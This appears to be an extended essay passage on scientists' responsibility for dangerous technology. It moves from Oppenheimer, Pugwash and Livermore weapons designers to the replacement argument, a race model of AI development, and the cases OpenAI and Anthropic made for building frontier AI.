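Born had also just won a Nobel Prize, for work he had done 28 years earlier, and wanted to use it to promote peace. This is reasonable, because someone millions will listen to has more reason than most to speak up. But the public may not notice where the laureate's knowledge ends. The chemist Linus Pauling made this harder to see. *The Nobel Soapbox*, a hostile essay about scientists in politics from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, quotes a 1963 statement in which Pauling said that war must be abolished if the human race was to survive. He said he based this conclusion on a "thorough and careful analysis"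 of the facts, not on ethical principles. Science could show what a nuclear war would do to people, but whether abolishing war was the only way to avoid one was a political question. Supporters of deterrence or arms limits had the same facts and answered it differently.

### Guilt as a source of authority

Guilt is closely related to causation, but it is a feeling, and a person can have it without having done anything wrong. Its most famous expression is Oppenheimer's 1947 remark, which Drueding quotes, that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." He made guilt sound like an insight that other people lack. According to Thorpe's *Oppenheimer* (2006), he reflected in a lecture the following year on the paradox that science, which modern culture regards as the opposite of coercion, had become a main instrument of violence.

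A confession is some evidence that the speaker is sincere, because people don't usually volunteer to look bad, but not that he is right about what to do next. Remorse may even make his judgement worse, if he comes to favour whichever policy would relieve it. And confessing doesn't always make a person look bad. According to a popular story, von Neumann said that people sometimes confess to a sin in order to take credit for it, though his exact words are uncertain because others reported them in several versions. The remark is unkind, but only someone who has changed history can repent of having done so, and an audience may notice the speaker's importance more than his remorse.

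In 1965, Oppenheimer explained that the sin he had meant was pride. He said the physicists had altered the course of history and had "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man", which was "not the natural business of a scientist". This changes the lesson of the earlier remark. Campaigning against the bomb might make up for the sin of building it, but if the sin was thinking that physicists know best, a physicist who campaigns on the strength of being a physicist may be committing it again. Oppenheimer gave this explanation eighteen years after the remark and eleven years after the government revoked his security clearance, so it may reflect what he had come to believe more than what he meant at the time.

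Guilt can also repel the person a scientist hopes to persuade. Oppenheimer met Truman in October 1945 and, as the story goes, told him that he had blood on his hands. In a letter to Dean Acheson the next year, Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of his time wringing his hands. The story comes mainly from Truman and the people he told, and the versions differ. In one, Truman replied that the blood was on his own hands, and in another he offered a handkerchief. There is no known transcript. The letter is good evidence of Truman's contempt but weaker evidence of what Oppenheimer said, and it doesn't show whether a less emotional appeal would have worked better.

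Critics have used this guilt to dismiss Oppenheimer's opinions. The Ethics and Public Policy Center attributes his ambivalence about the bomb to guilt and "a romantic attachment to communism". Even if that were true, his opinions could still be correct.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Born's letter came at the start of the best-known attempt to organise a warning. Russell had met Rotblat, a former Manhattan Project physicist, in April 1954 at a BBC programme about an American hydrogen bomb test. In December, Russell gave a radio talk called *Man's Peril* to an estimated seven million people. Born then suggested that Nobel laureates from several countries sign a joint statement. Einstein agreed and signed shortly before his death in April 1955, and Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in July. Nine of the eleven signers had won Nobel Prizes, including Bridgman.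 Jalloh argues that Bridgman objected only to treating such work as a scientist's duty. If so, he could sign without contradicting himself.

The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, insisted that the Manifesto call for a conference of scientists. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, offered to pay for it if the scientists met in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. In July 1957, 22 scientists gathered there in a one-room schoolhouse, among them Szilard, Rotblat and three members of a Soviet delegation. They kept reporters out so that everyone could speak freely, and issued a statement at the end. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still work on disarmament.

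According to Nickerson, Russell thought scientists had a special responsibility because their work had unintentionally caused the danger. He also thought their training enabled them to be neutral intellectually, even if not emotionally. He wanted Communists and anti-Communists to sign the same statement. He was an anti-Communist himself, and told Joliot-Curie that he wanted to work with him precisely because Joliot-Curie was a Communist.

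This last idea is better than the one about training. If people with opposed politics agree on a fact, outsiders have some reason to believe it, whether or not scientists are unusually detached. But this helps only with matters on which the signers agree. They could agree that a war with hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily on how to prevent one. Russell recognised this in a letter to Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who also signed, when he said that avoiding war was a political matter in which scientists "have no special competence". He later said that scientists had met their collective responsibility once they had explained in simple language what a nuclear war would involve, and that anything further they did, they did as citizens. But he didn't always keep to this limit, and in an unpublished statement he wanted scientists to use the facts to develop "movements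 of mass resistance in all countries".

Rotblat was more confident that scientific habits would carry over into politics. He argued that scientists already trusted each other's integrity and could build on this trust by discussing political problems with "rational analysis and objective inquiry". He also wrote that scientists were "not a superior class of humans", only people trained to examine a problem without prejudice. The Pugwash meeting gave this view some support, since delegates from both sides of the Cold War did manage to talk. But trust among scientists didn't keep politics out of the meeting. At the opening session, Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who spoke both languages, noticed that the Soviet translator was adding propaganda to a Soviet delegate's statements.

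### Why other scientists declined

The conference organisers sent 64 invitations. Thirty scientists accepted, but eight of those did not attend. Rotblat recalled that many people had previous engagements, some suspected a political bias, and only a small minority said such matters were none of a scientist's business. He was an organiser, so he may have believed some polite excuses. The letters Nickerson found in Russell's archive are more informative, although most are about signing the Manifesto.

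Several scientists thought that everyone already knew the danger. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked what relevant new information a declaration could contain, and Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, wrote that the destruction from a hydrogen-bomb war "doesn't need scientists to point out". If they were right, scientists had nothing new to warn people about. But people can know about a danger without taking it seriously, and the Manifesto may have helped change that. Born had also seen the limits of a general warning and told Russell that physicists needed to make "more positive suggestions".

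Adrian had another, better reason. He was informally involved with the bodies investigating the risks of hydrogen bomb tests, and wanted to remain free to advise impartially. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, whose group was collecting data on the effects of the weapons, similarly feared that signing would compromise the work. Both thought that if they campaigned now, officials might trust them less later, though they did not deny that scientists have a duty to warn. In some cases they could be right. An adviser who has signed a manifesto against nuclear tests can still measure fallout accurately, but a government that wants to test will find it easier to ignore the measurements.

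Others doubted that the statement would achieve anything. The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli thought that scientists alone could not supply the "ethical force" needed to move governments. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn pointed out that Eisenhower, Stalin and every other leader had already declared their love of peace, and feared that the Soviet side would use the resolution as propaganda. The American chemist Harold Urey disliked signing alongside Communists from democratic countries and mentioned Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British. Russell had wanted Communists to sign so that the statement would persuade people on both sides, but their names put off some of the scientists he most wanted.

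The cancer researcher Alexander Haddow declined too, partly because he could not agree with every word. After the Manifesto came out, he congratulated Russell on his courage and wondered "whether I may have failed in my duty". Like most of the others, he agreed with Russell that scientists have some responsibility but disagreed about how to meet it.

### Competence, character and democracy

By the early 1960s, scientists had a regular place in American government, and critics were examining the habits they brought to it. *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics* (Schilling, 1962) described a tendency among scientists to take on "the whole problem" instead of the part that officials had asked about. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said he kept scientists' work in compartments partly because otherwise they "would never do their own job". Some had advised him on how to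 collect the garbage at Los Alamos. At a security hearing, a member asked the physicist Jerrold Zacharias whether a study of electronics should stick to electronics. Zacharias answered that he would not direct a project that restrictive.

The same habit can be very useful, as in another of Schilling's examples. In 1935, British officials asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy aircraft or their crews. He reported that this was apparently infeasible, but added that one would have to find the aircraft first and that radio might help with that, which led to radar. A narrower answer would have been correct but much less valuable. The Franck committee did something similar when it moved from how the bomb worked to what would happen once other countries had it. But nobody could run a trial of international control, whereas engineers could test Watson-Watt's suggestion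 within months.

Schilling also noted that scientists lack a tradition of "civilian control". Army officers, who have one, learn to give their advice and then carry out the decision even if they argued against it. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested in 1961 that it might be easier to teach a capable scientist about politics than a politician about science. That may be true of the facts each would have to learn, but Seaborg's suggestion leaves out that politicians make the decision because voters can remove them.

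In *Scientists, Seers and Strategy* (1963), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned the competence of scientists who spoke about nuclear strategy with a confidence that their knowledge of physics did not justify. He was right that designing a weapon and predicting how a rival government will respond to it are different skills. But strategists were open to a similar complaint. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, pointed out that social scientists, not military planners, had written the academic literature on strategy, and he accused policymakers of using short-run calculations to rationalise choices that were irrational in the long run. Neither group had ever observed a war between two nuclear powers, so both had good reason to be modest.

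Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, mocked the idea that scientists should run the world because they are slightly better than other people. He attributed the idea to the novelist C. P. Snow in a talk that appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*. Hutchins thought scientists were honest in their work because fraud would ruin their reputations, so their honesty there was little evidence of how they behaved elsewhere. He recalled the chairman of a scientific department who refused to appoint a leading astronomer because the man was Indian and black. A few stories from one university can't show that scientists are worse than other people, as Hutchins jokingly claimed, but they do weaken Rotblat's hope that people trained to be objective about stars or atoms will be objective about everything else.

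The democratic objection is that nobody elected scientists, however competent and good they are. Critics have therefore said that they should be "on tap, not on top", a phrase that The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* repeats in its account of Szilard. This is a strong objection to scientists making decisions, but a warning leaves the decision with somebody else. The Franck committee addressed the Secretary of War and asked for the judgement of the highest political leaders, and Szilard asked Truman to make the decision himself. Neither appeal changed the plan to bomb Japan, and voters' ignorance of the bomb was a greater danger to democracy in 1945 than the scientists' warnings.

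Campaigning is harder to defend, because a famous scientist has more influence than an ordinary voter, and that influence may come from discoveries unrelated to the question. But generals and company directors have more influence too, and a public argument at least gives opponents a chance to answer. After the war, for example, Rabinowitch, who had helped draft the Franck Report, began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine in which scientists argued about nuclear policy and anyone could read and dispute what they said.

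Critics sometimes treated the campaigners as more uniform than they were. Davidon, in *Blind to Reality*, complained that the political scientist Robert Gilpin had put Szilard, Pauling, Rabinowitch, the Pugwash Conferences and several other groups into a single "control" school, and so dismissed their positions without analysing them. These people were making different claims, so someone can reject Pauling's view that the facts alone required the abolition of war and still accept the Franck committee's estimate of how long the American lead would last.

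In the late 1940s, the atomic scientists' own organisations began to tell members to separate their political opinions from scientific facts. Drueding regards this as a retreat forced by the anti-communist climate, and argues that nobody can draw a line between the scientific and the political. Anti-communist pressure did damage careers, but the rule was still a good one. Many questions about the bomb were both scientific and political, but scientists' individual statements about them were usually easier to sort. Other physicists could check the estimate that a bomb could destroy ten square miles of a city, while the proposal that America renounce the bomb was for voters and their representatives to consider.

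## The claim that responsible people should build it before others do

In 1939, Szilard persuaded Einstein to warn Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Six years later, he asked Truman to hold the bomb back. The two requests are consistent, because in 1939 Szilard feared that only Hitler would have the bomb, and by July 1945 Germany had surrendered. Scientists who reason as Szilard did in 1939 see themselves as protectors. They believe that a dangerous technology is coming and that responsible people should build it before others do.

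### Gas, the bomb and deterrence

Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's work on poison gas in the First World War, supervised the first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915. Otto Hahn, a younger chemist he recruited, later recalled objecting that international law forbade such weapons. Haber answered that the French had already tried gas-filled rifle ammunition, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. This was a plausible view in 1915, when armies were losing thousands of men for a few hundred yards of ground and shells killed people as horribly as gas did. Haber still defended gas after Germany lost. NDU Press (2020) quotes him as saying, when he received the Nobel Prize, that no army could ignore gas in a future war and that it was "a higher form of killing".

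Einstein and Szilard had better grounds for fear. Hahn and a colleague had split the uranium nucleus in Berlin the previous winter, so German physicists knew at least as much as anyone else. Einstein also told Roosevelt in the letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. His requests were modest, mainly regular contact between the government and physicists, money for experiments and a supply of uranium. If only Germany had the bomb, it could destroy cities or force governments to surrender without facing retaliation in kind, whereas an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using his. Lamperti (2012) points out in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* that the prospect of a German bomb was bad enough to make Einstein abandon a lifetime's pacifism.

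The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the people who designed nuclear warheads there, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. The laboratory was secret, so he couldn't follow them to work. In a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* (Gusterson), he explains that he instead interviewed dozens of them, lodged with laboratory employees, went to church and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues. He had expected right-wing Republicans, but more of the scientists were liberal than conservative, and about 70 per cent were active Christians. Some told him it was more ethical to work on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones, because land mines and napalm maim and kill people, whereas nuclear weapons exist to deter war. One was proud of having saved millions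 of lives by preventing a third world war.

Livermore scientist Paul Brown gave the fullest version of this view in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989), a talk to a conference on military research. He argued that critics who ask about the consequences of building nuclear weapons forget the consequences of not building them. In his view, a deterrent can weaken as the other side changes its forces. Weapons that can survive an attack make a first strike less tempting, and safer weapons are less likely to go off by accident. Brown thought the underlying problem needed political and social solutions, and that weapons scientists could only "buy time" for them.

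### The replacement argument

The protector's case usually relies on the replacement argument, that one may build a dangerous thing because others, probably worse, would build it anyway. It has four premises:

1. Somebody will build it whatever we do.
2. If we stay out, a worse actor will build it.
3. Our taking part improves the outcome.
4. Our taking part does not speed up the race.

The last premise can be weakened to allow a protector to speed up the race slightly, as long as this does less harm than her presence does good. If all four premises are true, the conclusion is hard to reject, except for people who think some kinds of work are wrong whatever the consequences.

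### Someone else would take the job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse behind the first premise in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He imagines a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that this would excuse almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or a torturer. But he judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he can't reject the excuse just because its implications are repugnant.

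He also doesn't think it helps to ask, "What if everyone did that?" The fair question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change.

Glover's better reply is that two candidates for the same job rarely have the same effects. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the person who replaces him might never have done. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover accepts that, despite these side effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

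If a scientist turns down a vacancy at a laboratory, the laboratory can hire someone else. A junior weapons designer at Livermore is in roughly this position. People who start a programme, or whose reputation persuades a government to start one, are much harder to replace. The excuse that someone else would build it anyway is therefore weakest for famous scientists and founders, who are also the most likely to offer it in public.

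Even Einstein may have been more replaceable than he seems. Roosevelt didn't approve a full atomic programme until 9 October 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter, and by then British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter brought the option to Roosevelt's attention, but it is much less clear that he would have decided differently without it.

### Rivals who weren't racing

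In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that American experts twice rushed to build a weapon because they were wrong about the rival. Hitler decided against a crash programme for a bomb in June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran German armaments, and the physicists on the project thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the men and materials for other weapons. The Manhattan Project therefore had no competitor for most of the time it ran.

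In the late 1950s, many American experts believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which had tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might have several hundred within two years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The experts called for a rapid American build-up. According to Belfield, the Soviet leaders had decided against a build-up of their own in 1958. In 1961, American intelligence estimated that they had four of these missiles, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by countering an illusory threat.

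Belfield suggests that these efforts brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps ten years and large missile forces by about five. Both numbers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and they assume that governments would have held back if the experts had. But he doesn't need exact numbers to show that people who build a weapon for protection can create the danger they fear if they misjudge their rival. American work on the bomb also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole some of it.

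The usual reply is that the fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence of 1939. Lamperti thinks it would have been better if the Allies had never built the bomb, but he says that he could reach this view only with hindsight and knows of no well-informed Western physicist who held it in 1940 or 1941. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article itself says that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942, given how little they knew. The dates support this reply, because Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, eight months before Hitler's decision, when American spies had no German decision to discover.

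This is a good defence of starting the project, but it doesn't cover all of it. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos had established that there would be no German bomb. Officials didn't share this with Los Alamos, but according to Lamperti most people there came to understand it anyway. Rotblat left, but Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division, stayed, and recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered. He later wrote that leaving had never occurred to him, and that he regretted it. Most of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but few of them seem to have checked whether that reason still applied.

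Scientists could also help protect people from Hitler without building the bomb. The physicist Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, partly because he was already developing radar and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough of it. He was as strongly anti-Nazi as anyone at Los Alamos. Radar, unlike the bomb, helped to win the war against Germany, although Rabi couldn't have been sure of that when he chose.

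People who believed in the missile gap have a weaker excuse, because the American army and navy disputed the high estimates at the time and officials sidelined both services.

### Worse actors and better outcomes

The second premise was easy to accept in 1939 because Hitler was clearly worse than Roosevelt, but it is rarely that easy. Most of Gusterson's scientists felt strongly that Western countries were stable and rational enough to have nuclear weapons. They thought countries such as Iran and North Korea were not, and that it would be unethical to do the same work there. Some governments are more dangerous than others. But Haber also believed he was on the right side, and Tappin and McKay found that people rate their own trustworthiness generously. A protector therefore needs evidence that would convince someone with no stake in the race, such as how a government has treated its own citizens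 or how a company has handled past accidents.

The third premise is that her taking part improves the outcome, which requires more than good intentions. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, told an army major that since the Germans had no bomb, the Americans wouldn't have to use theirs. The major replied, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it." Rotblat said General Groves told a dinner in March 1944 that the whole purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. He was recalling this many years later, so the wording may be unreliable. Goudsmit and Rotblat had both assumed that a weapon built to deter Germany would stay a deterrent, but nobody who controlled it had promised them that.

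Haber expected gas to shorten the war, but he did not account for his rivals building the weapon themselves. The British released chlorine in September 1915, both sides went on to use worse gases, and the war lasted until November 1918.

Livermore has a better claim to have improved things from inside. In 1982 its analysts told a presidential commission that all the suggested schemes for basing the new MX missile were flawed, although the laboratory was designing the missile's warhead. According to Brown, the commission's chairman thought industrial firms had been much more cautious about contradicting the Pentagon. Livermore's experts also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, when the Reagan administration was calling the Soviets likely violators. Few outsiders had both the knowledge and the access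 to contradict the government on these questions.

In *At Peace With The Bomb* (DeWitt, 1989), Hugh DeWitt, a physicist on the same staff, described managers who had opposed the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere and were now fighting proposals to lower the limit on underground ones. He thought they wanted to keep their power and prestige, and that the organisation ran largely on momentum. Brown rejected this kind of criticism, but both men could be right. A laboratory can give honest advice about one missile and still resist a treaty that threatens its main business. If the weapons were meant to allow time for political solutions, though, the laboratories' frequent opposition to such solutions is awkward.

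Brown also thought that each year without a war between the superpowers added to the evidence that deterrence was working, but each year added only a little. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent every year, there would still have been a 42 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 43 years he had in mind. Those years also don't show that the newest warheads contributed anything. Brown himself quotes Robert McNamara, a former Secretary of Defense, who thought that a few hundred weapons would be enough to deter an attack. Someone who fully accepts deterrence could therefore still doubt that it needed another generation of weapons designers.

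The designers' confidence may also have come from successful tests. MIT Technology Review, discussing Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*, explains that these tests gave them a sense of mastery over the weapons, which they extended to the political system meant to keep the weapons unused. A test can show that a warhead works, but not whether two frightened governments will behave sensibly. But in a passage of the book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a former laboratory administrator said that most employees had needed work, been offered good pay, and never thought much about whether the work was moral.

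### What a careful entrant adds to the risk

A protector may admit that she speeds up the race but say the effect is too small to matter. In a story by Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They then develop scruples, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have still lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that brings a dangerous technology forward by two weeks is responsible for those two weeks, even if nobody could identify them afterwards.

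The effect may also grow. Glover uses "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something influences how many others do it, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. His examples come from money and elections, but arms races fit the pattern well. When a laboratory joins a race, its rivals have a reason to hurry, which in turn gives the laboratory a reason to go faster.

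Whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining a race depends on its chance of winning and on how much the competition raises both companies' risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company is building a dangerous machine alone, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A careful company, whose machine would carry a 10 per cent risk, could enter with an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 20 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the careless company is at 45 per cent and the careful one at 25, so the overall risk rises to 35 per cent. The careful company has then made disaster more likely by entering, even though it is safer than its rival. With an even chance of winning, it would leave the overall risk unchanged if racing added 10 points. If racing adds 15,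 it needs a 75 per cent chance of winning to avoid raising the risk.

Now suppose that racing adds no risk, but the careful company isn't sure that the rival exists. If the rival is real, entering cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 20. If not, entering raises it from zero to 10, because the careful company is the only one building the machine. It should therefore enter only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the rival is real. It can enter with less confidence if it is able to find out whether anyone else is building and will stop if nobody is, because starting by mistake then adds little risk. This is why the failure to stop in 1944 matters so much to the case for having started.

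### The race model

The 15 points in this example are an assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such an increase could arise. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

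A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that, in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now slightly more likely. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

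*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. That chance rises to 67 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with five. If there are only two teams and they halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero.

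Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. If both teams in the first case know exactly how capable each of them is, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This complicates Belfield's lesson. Good intelligence would have shown that Germany had dropped out, which would have been a reason to slow down, but in another race it could show that a rival is only a month behind.

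The model adds two things to the replacement argument. First, all teams choose their level of safety under pressure, and none is careful or careless by nature, so a protector can't assume that she will still be at 10 per cent once the race has started. Second, a scientist who is certain that her side is responsible and the other side is not will see the rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. This is a high *e*, and it makes her willing to take more risks to win, so her conviction that she is the protector adds to the danger of the race.

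The percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one winner, that safety always slows a team down and that no government steps in. They also find that extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second leaves so little value in waiting.

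### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman stated the first two premises in an email to Elon Musk that later became public through their legal dispute. He thought that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter stated a version of the third, that the company had to be at the cutting edge to influence what advanced AI does to society. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls its position a bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rest of the industry.

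The first premise is easier to believe here than it was in the atomic case, because several companies are openly building AI. But founders add a company to the field instead of filling a position someone else would have taken, and nobody knows how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, or OpenAI without Anthropic. As for the second premise, OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Both groups thought they would be more careful, but each added another competitor, which increases the danger in most versions of the race model.

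Their best defence is that a careful company can help without winning the race. If it finds a way to make AI safer and its rivals adopt it, everyone's risk falls. In the hypothetical example, where racing adds 15 points, the careful company's entry would leave the overall risk unchanged if its methods took 10 points off the careless company's risk. Whether real companies have had so large an effect is an empirical question, which no one can settle by pointing to their good intentions.

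Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) may not even be in the racer's own interest, because it leaves less time for caution and makes opponents more likely to race too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that other people's racing doesn't prove that going faster is beneficial. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

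A company can reply that if it stopped alone, the others would carry on. This is probably true, but it supports a limit on everyone at least as well as it supports building. A company that races only because its rivals do should welcome an enforceable agreement that binds every company. It should also be able to say in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI's charter did promise that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The weakness is that OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and would do so when it had the most to lose by stopping.

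## Refusing, resigning or staying to influence from inside

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, which rules out some jobs, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but if George refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research much harder.

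The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George in 1973. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* uses him to introduce students to problems with utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. A utilitarian will probably tell George to take the weapons job. Suppose the rival would develop three new weapons and George only one. If George takes the job, there will be two fewer weapons and he can feed his family. The replacement argument is strongest in a case like this, where the rival exists and is clearly worse.

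### Four ways to judge George

Williams objected more to the utilitarian's reasoning than to his answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises his two complaints, that utilitarianism holds people responsible for what others do and that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with integrity. Williams thought a person has integrity when his actions come from the convictions he has built his life around. George's opposition to these weapons is such a conviction, but the utilitarian treats it as one preference among many, which George should drop because his rival, a stranger, is zealous. If the rival goes on to build three weapons, they result from the rival's aims, not George's.

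Integrity is therefore a reason to refuse, but Williams didn't think it was always decisive. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners from execution by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. Jim also has much better evidence than George, because the prisoners are in front of him, while George has only an older colleague's guess about what a rival will do over a whole career.

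Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. It is also a reason for George not to take the job, since he would be partly responsible for the one weapon. Complicity comes in degrees, so the laboratory's cleaner is less complicit than its chemists. A well-known scientist can be complicit without doing any of the work, if she lends her name to a project.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote about dirty hands in the same year. His main example is a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in the city. Walzer thought that the politician might be right to give the order but would still have done wrong, and that a good politician would feel this guilt and not explain it away. Applied to George, this view supports taking the job if it really prevents two weapons, but not with a clear conscience. The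 view fits George less well than a politician, who has accepted an office in which other people depend on him for results. It is also easy to abuse, because feeling guilty demands very little of a weapons scientist. Walzer thought that people with dirty hands should suffer some penalty, and he saw that there is usually nobody to impose it.

George may also refuse for a bad reason. In a 1976 essay, Williams discussed moral self-indulgence, which is acting out of concern for one's own virtue rather than for the people affected. George would be self-indulgent if he turned the job down mainly because he can't bear to be the sort of man who makes these weapons, rather than because they choke people to death. Critics are tempted to make this charge whenever a refusal will do no good, but Williams thought it often failed, since people can act on a deep conviction without thinking about their own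 virtue. The charge concerns George's motive, so even if it is true, it doesn't follow that he ought to take the job. It can also apply to people who stay, such as a scientist who enjoys thinking of herself as the only responsible person in a dangerous laboratory.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. A customer who dislikes a firm's bread can buy another brand or complain to the manager. The manager can see from lost sales that something is wrong, but he learns what it is from a complaint, and he may listen more carefully if he knows the customer could go elsewhere. People can also do both, as when an official resigns and explains why in public.

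Hirschman argued that leaving an organisation achieves less when nobody can escape what it produces. A physicist who leaves a bomb project still lives in a world with the bomb, unlike a customer who can avoid bad bread by changing brands.

A refusal or resignation can affect policy by depriving a project of a skill that is hard to replace, or by changing the mind of someone who learns of it. One that does neither may still be right, but it helps only the person who refuses or resigns.

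### Meitner and Rotblat

Lise Meitner had worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin for decades before she fled the Nazis in 1938. That winter, she and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that Hahn's latest experiment had split the uranium nucleus. She was later invited to join the Allied bomb project. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, a Scientific American opinion article by the mathematician Y Cooper.

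The argument from integrity clearly supports Lise Meitner's refusal to work on the atomic bomb. She doesn't seem to have been self-indulgent, since her objection was about the bomb and she made no public display of refusing. The problem of dirty hands gives the best argument against her. If Germany had been close to a bomb, others would have had to do the work that protected her. Otto Frisch knew the same physics and had the same reasons to fear Hitler, and he went to Los Alamos. Her refusal doesn't seem to have slowed the project, which had many other physicists, and there is no sign that she expected it to.

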